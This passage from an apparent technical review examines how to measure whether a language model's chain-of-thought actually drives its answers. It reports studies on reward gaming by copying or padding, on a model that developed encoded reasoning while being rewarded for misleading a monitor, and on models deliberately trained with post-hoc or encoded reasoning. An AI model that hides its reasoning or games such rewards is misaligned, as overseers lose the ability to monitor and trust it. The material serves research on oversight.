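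| Reward | Prompt | Two or more copies | Information estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Standard | 3.8% | 0.051 | 81.6% |
| Mutual information | Mentions predictability | 55.1% | 0.064 | 91.3% |
| Mutual information | Explains the exploit | 26.0% | 0.058 | 90.0% |
| Task reward only | Standard | 0.6% | 0.039 | 91.4% |
| Task reward only | Explains the exploit | 2.0% | 0.041 | 89.8% |

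A judge model found deliberate gaming in at most 1.1% of chains, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward. However, merely mentioning predictability raised the share of chains with repeated copies from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the information estimate rose by about a quarter. Copying can inflate the estimate even when it isn't deliberate, although it adds little when the other chains predict the same answer.

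The estimate also depends on the model reading its own chains, so training on it can reward reasoning that only the model understands. The researchers tested this on simple equations by rewarding Qwen2.5-3B for convincing a monitor that its answer would be wrong. In one of five runs, the model developed an extreme form of encoded reasoning. That run had by far the highest information estimate, but the model mostly failed the task. The researchers suggest computing the probabilities with another model, such as the monitor, which wouldn't benefit from a private code. On the coding task, too strong a reward made some of the 3-billion-parameter model's outputs degenerate, with no code in them.

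### Does rewarding correct answers produce load-bearing reasoning?

If ordinary training already made models depend on their reasoning, these extra rewards would be unnecessary. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this in April 2026 with two measures:

- Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) cuts the chain after every token and compares the probability of the model's answer at that point with its probability after the full chain. It averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, a measure that is zero when they are equal. A score near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason.
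- Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) deletes exact statements of the answer and gives the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, with and without the question. The chain scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only its answers. CIR fell on 19 of them, and SR fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

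Yu and colleagues then trained the model on the same puzzles without reasoning. This worked better than training with reasoning on puzzles where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, by an average of 5.3 percentage points, but 18 points worse on the others. Low scores identified puzzles on which the model didn't need its reasoning, which supports the measures. The main results come from one small model and puzzles it could often learn to solve without reasoning. They show that a model's answer isn't guaranteed to depend on its reasoning, but they don't show that such dependence is rare in larger models.

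On eight puzzles with scores near zero, the researchers first trained the model on 64 worked explanations from o3-mini, a stronger model. With this training, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding CIR or SR to the reward for correct answers also raised both measures without lowering accuracy.

Using CIR as a reward encourages a model to withhold the answer until the end of its reasoning. If CIR cuts the pen calculation only after each sentence, the probabilities of 75 are 0.50, 0.98 and 0.98, and the score is 0.06. Two empty sentences followed by "The answer is 75", with probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.97, would score 0.24. Yu and colleagues' models probably didn't raise their scores this way, since SR, which deletes the stated answer, rose as well. But a model can raise SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues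 also removed paraphrases of the question before scoring, and the improvement remained.

### What each reward leaves open

None of these rewards compares the reasoning with matched filler or equally fluent text, so most control for length and fluency only indirectly, if at all.

| Reward | Blocked by design | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, averaged or not | Weak baselines, blind guessing | Lucky guesses, and gains from length, filler or fluency that differ between chains |
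| Probability | Weak baselines | The same, and guessing costs less than with log-probability |
| Group-level | Weak baselines | Lucky guesses, length, filler and fluency; wrong guesses cost little if another chain in the group is right |
| RLP | Weak baselines, copying the next token from the text | Extra computation, imitation of the passage's style |
| MIG | Repeating a stated answer, recovering from a self-inflicted loss, skipping the steps | The first statement of the answer, invalid steps, extra chances for long chains |
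| Mutual information | Length, filler and style effects common to all chains | Copying outputs that differ between chains, private codes |
| CIR | Reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer | Padding before a late answer |
| SR | Exact copies of the answer | Hints and reworded answers; repeating the question, unless paraphrases are removed |
| Correct answers alone | Persuasive reasoning for a wrong answer | Reasoning that the model doesn't use |

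## Combining the controls and testing the measures

None of the training rewards applies all the controls, but an experimenter who only wants to measure a finished model can apply them one after another to the same question. The table does this for the pen question, with a new set of invented probabilities:

| Text after the question | Probability of 75 | Change from the row above (nats) | Label for the change |
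|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | | |
| Filler | 0.25 | +0.22 | Extra computation |
| Reasoning about an unrelated problem | 0.24 | −0.04 | Form |
| Both equations, with the final 75 masked | 0.70 | +1.07 | Content before the result |
| Both equations, without the answer line | 0.95 | +0.31 | Stated result |
| Full reasoning | 0.98 | +0.03 | Answer line |

The five changes add up to 1.59 nats, the gain from the full reasoning compared with no reasoning. About two thirds of this gain comes from the content of the equations before they reach 75.

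The sum is exact whatever texts are in the middle rows, as with the gains of single steps, so it isn't evidence that the labels are right. If the unrelated reasoning misled the reader and gave 75 a probability of 0.06, as the date calculation did earlier, form would account for −1.43 nats and content for 2.46, but the total would still be 1.59.

A weak baseline distorts only the first change. If the model gave the answer 75 a probability of 0.10 with an empty reasoning block, extra computation would seem to account for 0.92 nats instead of 0.22, even though the filler would be no more useful.

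The shares also depend on the order in which the parts are compared, as they did for single steps. If the experimenter adds the answer line straight after the filler and the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.97, the line gets 1.36 nats instead of 0.03, which leaves almost nothing for the equations.

Paraphrase works better as a side check than as another row, because a good paraphrase should leave the probability unchanged.

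### From one question to a dataset

A breakdown for one question is weak evidence about a model in general, so the experimenter has to average over many questions. Every condition should use the same questions, and the experimenter should subtract one condition's result from another's within each question before averaging. This pairing keeps differences in difficulty between questions from obscuring the effect of the reasoning.

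The average also needs an interval that shows how much it could vary by chance. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a paired bootstrap to compare models before and after training. They first computed the difference for each of 500 test questions. Then they drew 500 of those questions at random with replacement and averaged their differences. They repeated the draw until they had 1,000 averages, and took the middle 95% as the interval. The same method works for the difference between reasoning and filler.

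Sun and colleagues generated one chain per question by always picking the most likely token. A model in normal use writes different chains each time, so an experimenter should sample several per question, but scores for the same question aren't independent. Suppose 16 chains are scored for each of 100 questions. The questions' true average gains have a standard deviation of 1 nat, and the gains for each question's chains have the same standard deviation around that question's average. Treating all 1,600 scores as independent gives a standard error of √(2/1600) = 0.035 nats for the overall mean gain. The correct figure is √(1/100 + 1/1600) = 0.10 nats, about three times as large.

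To account for this, the experimenter clusters the bootstrap by question, which means drawing whole questions and keeping all the chains for each question together. In this example, more chains per question would barely reduce the error, whereas four times as many questions would halve it.

There is some evidence that repeated samples matter. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, examined six kinds of method for detecting unfaithful reasoning, using 14,996 chains from eight models. They changed things that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a chain's wording or language, and repeated the tests with different random seeds. More than 80% of the instability in the verdicts came from the seeds. When they combined four seeds, existing detectors scored almost as high on their robustness measure as a detector they had trained specifically to be stable (0.71 against 0.72). The share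 of instability due to seeds may differ for a likelihood score, since these tests used verdicts on faithfulness.

### Models with known faults

Good statistics can't show whether a score detects the right thing. Testing that is hard because nobody knows exactly how an ordinary model reached its answer. Liu and colleagues, who use the bounded ratio described earlier, therefore trained models with deliberate faults. They tested three metrics, each of which compares the probability of the model's own answer before and after a change to the reasoning:

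- Necessity removes the reasoning and tells the model not to write any. A score near zero means that the answer was about as likely without it.
- Paraphrasability rewords the reasoning while keeping its meaning and length. A score near zero means that the wording didn't matter, and a score near −1 means that the answer became very unlikely.
- Substantivity replaces the reasoning with the same number of tokens of reasoning about another puzzle. A score near zero means that the content didn't matter.

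GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a check with Gemini 2.0 Flash gave similar scores.

The researchers started from OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, and used three kinds of puzzle. One asks for the fewest swaps that make a string of zeros and ones alternate, another involves calculating dates, and the third asks for the largest connected group of ones in a grid. For each puzzle, they trained a healthy model on 5,000 examples with correct reasoning. They also trained a model with each of these faults:

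- In post-hoc reasoning, the model writes steps to justify an answer it already has. As described earlier, its training questions already contained the answer.
- In encoded reasoning, the steps lead to the answer, but the model writes them in a private code that an ordinary reader wouldn't understand.
- In internalised reasoning, the model works out the answer without putting the relevant steps into words. This is the model described earlier whose training examples contained reasoning about a different puzzle.

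Each fault should produce its own pattern of scores:

| Reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Post-hoc | Near zero | No prediction | No prediction |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |

Liu and colleagues measured each model at four points during training and compared its scores with those of the original model. They expressed the gap as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. On all three puzzles, the necessity measure detected the post-hoc model, the paraphrasability measure detected the encoded model, and the substantivity measure detected the internalised model.

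Paraphrasability detected encoded reasoning most clearly early in training, and the signal then weakened, for instance on the grid puzzle, so a developer who tested only the final model could miss the encoded reasoning. Substantivity should have stayed the same for the encoded model, but at the last measurement its difference from the original model was still positive on the date puzzle and slightly negative on the grid puzzle. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer training might bring it closer to the expected value. They also had trouble keeping the encoded and internalised models accurate, which may explain some of the deviations.

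The post-hoc test was easier than it sounds because the post-hoc model's prompt still stated the correct answer when the researchers removed the reasoning to compute necessity. Almost any competent model could copy that answer and would therefore score low on necessity. The signal did grow during training, so the prompt may not explain all of it. But the experiment doesn't show whether necessity can detect a model that settles on an answer by itself and then writes a justification, which is the case that matters for monitoring.

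The substantivity test also closely matched the internalised model's training, in which the model learned to answer after reasoning about another puzzle. The test supplied the same kind of reasoning, with the same instruction to write it. This situation was unfamiliar to the other models, which could have lowered the probability of their answers whether or not they relied on the content of the reasoning.

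The experiment therefore shows that the metrics respond to strong faults designed to match them. It compares average scores, so it doesn't measure how often the metrics would misjudge a single chain. It also assumes the original model is free of these faults, which nobody could verify. If the original model already had some, comparing the trained models with it would understate their faults.

### Comparison with human labels

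FaithCoT-Bench, the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, tests detection methods on ordinary chains, using the two experts' labels as the standard. One measure of success was Cohen's kappa, here multiplied by 100, so that 0 means no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement. These are the results for several of the eleven methods on AQuA, the set of algebra problems:

| Method | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
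|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | −10.0 | −9.1 |
| Information gain | −2.5 | 8.7 |
| Answer tracing | −3.3 | −13.8 |
| Paraphrasing | 21.1 | 2.4 |
| Removing steps | 28.0 | 9.0 |
| Early answering | 33.7 | 8.5 |
| Adding mistakes | 54.0 | 10.7 |
| Language model judging the whole chain | 63.2 | 66.5 |

For Llama, information gain agreed with the experts no better than chance, while adding mistakes to the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed scored 54.0. But that was the second method's best result across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and it scored only 10.7 with Qwen on the same problems. Small differences in the table mean little because each dataset had at most 100 questions. For example, random guessing scored about −10, though it should average about zero.

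The failure of information gain is little evidence about the answer-likelihood gain, because the benchmark's version of information gain leaves out the answer. It is H(C) − H(C|Q), where C is the chain and Q is the question, so it measures how much easier the chain is to predict once the model has seen the question. A calculation about pens is easier to predict after a question about pens, whether or not the model uses the calculation.

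Answer tracing is much more similar to the gain. It tracks the probability of the final answer through the chain and treats a general rise as a sign of faithfulness. Its kappa was below zero in seven of the eight combinations of open model and dataset, so this failure is harder to dismiss. However, a false calculation written to support the professor's guess of 65 would produce the same rise as a genuine mistake.

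The labels are also a problem because the experts judged the text. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step (24% of cases), followed by an explanation that focused on the chosen option and neglected the others (20%). A chain that reads "7 × 12 = 84, so 75 are left" skips the subtraction, but the model may still have relied on the 84. The label would then be "unfaithful" even though the reasoning strongly influenced the answer.

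Some labels are also debatable. In one published example, the question was what "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concluded that it didn't stand for anything. The experts marked this as unfaithful because the model had supposedly reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the conclusion follows from the word's origin. The experts' final agreement was high, with a kappa of 81.0 to 97.2, but this overstates how clear the cases were because the experts had discussed disputed cases and discarded those they couldn't resolve.

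The language-model judge had an advantage over the other methods because it read the same text as the experts, and its prompt defined unfaithfulness much as their instructions did. Its high agreement with the experts shows that it can apply those definitions, but not that it can detect what happened inside the model.

The benchmark is still related to influence. Adding mistakes directly tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning, and for Llama's algebra it matched the labels fairly well. Shen and colleagues explain that each step in such problems depends closely on the one before, so a mistake carries through to the answer if the model uses the reasoning. Answer tracing only observes the original chain, so it is less suited to distinguishing reasoning the model needed from a justification. The results are a good reason not to use likelihood scores to label individual chains as faithful.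 But they can't show whether the scores measure influence on the answer, because the labels don't record that influence.

### Unlearning the steps

The tests so far change the text that a model reads. Tutek and colleagues introduced a test in 2025 that changes the model instead, by making it unlearn what a reasoning step says. Sun and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Split the chain into steps and select one.
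2. Train a copy of the model to make the important words in that step less likely. A penalty keeps the copy's predictions for a sample of other steps close to the original model's.
3. Ask the copy the question again and see whether its answer changes.
4. Repeat this for every step, starting each time from the original model.

The original version of the test counts a chain as faithful if unlearning at least one step changes the answer. Sun and colleagues added a graded version that measures the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer. On one A100 GPU, the test took about 20 minutes per question, compared with 0.04 seconds for cutting the chain short.

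The copy answers without any reasoning in the prompt, so the test applies only to questions where the original model gives the same answer with and without its chain, as Zaman and Srivastava explain in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). The answer-likelihood gain often runs into the ceiling problem on these questions, so the two measures could complement each other.

Unlearning, though, tests whether the model needs the knowledge a step describes, while removing or changing the step in the text tests whether the model uses what it has written. Suppose a model has learned that 7 × 12 is 84 and uses this to answer the pen question directly. If unlearning the multiplication changes its answer, the written step would count as faithful, even though the model did the multiplication internally and didn't use the text.

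Unlearning can also change an answer by damaging the model more generally. Numbers and mathematical symbols appear in many calculations, so making "84" or "×" less likely may disrupt unrelated arithmetic. For this reason, Sun and colleagues consider the test hard to apply reliably to mathematics and code. In other subjects, the penalty limits the damage but can't guarantee that only one piece of knowledge has changed.

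As with the answer-likelihood gain, the remedy is to compare the result with that for text that lacks the relevant content. The experimenter can make the model unlearn a step about another question, or the shuffled words of the original step. Suppose, hypothetically, that unlearning the real steps changes 30% of answers and unlearning irrelevant steps changes 25%. Most of the score would then reflect general damage to the model. If unlearning the shuffled words had the same effect as unlearning the original step, the score would depend on the step's vocabulary rather than its meaning.

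### Training on one metric and testing the others

If all these metrics measured the same property, improving one should improve the rest. Sun and colleagues tested this with Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA (logic). They sampled 40 chains per question, scored them with one metric and picked the best and the worst. They then trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst, and scored the trained models on the other metrics.

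Four of the metrics edit the chain by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it. Training on one of these improved another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. About half would improve by chance even if training had no effect on the other metrics. The metrics are therefore related, but improving one doesn't reliably improve another.

The worst combination was training on added mistakes and testing with paraphrase, where the score fell in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A model scores well on added mistakes if its answer changes when the reasoning is altered, but scores well on paraphrase if its answer stays the same. Training on added mistakes could make the model react more strongly to any change, including one that keeps the meaning. An ideal model would react to "7 × 12 = 74" but not to "seven boxes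 of 12 make 84", and neither metric alone tests for both.

Sun and colleagues also conclude that the unlearning score is the more reliable one to train on, but their counts don't support a clear advantage. Training on it improved the other metrics in 47 of 55 cases (85%), while training on the four chain-editing metrics improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 (83%). The researchers left one combination of model and training method on LogiQA out of the 55 cases because its results were exceptionally poor. Including it lowers the 85% to 80% (48 of 60).

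The bootstrap intervals show that many of the changes weren't just noise from the choice of test questions. For Gemma on LogiQA, 43 of 50 intervals excluded zero, but nine of those were for declines. In one of the nine, a model trained to imitate chains that scored well on the added-mistakes metric got worse on that metric. The intervals don't cover differences between training runs, so retraining could give different results.

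A higher score can also come from a change in length or redundancy. Among the chains the researchers examined, those whose scores had risen most in Qwen's OpenBookQA results, eight had risen sharply only on added mistakes. All eight originally contained redundant explanation. After training, their average length fell from 899 to 730 characters, and their answers stayed correct. A single mistake is harder to correct from the rest of the text when there is less repetition, so the score rose even though the model may have reached its answer in the same way as before.

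Even full agreement between the metrics wouldn't prove that they identify the model's real process. Mohammad and colleagues prove that no test based only on a model's responses to changes can distinguish two processes that respond identically. One model might calculate 75 from its written equations, while another calculates it internally and changes its answer only when the text contradicts its result. If both gave the same answers with the same probabilities after every edit, every score based on editing the text would be the same for both.
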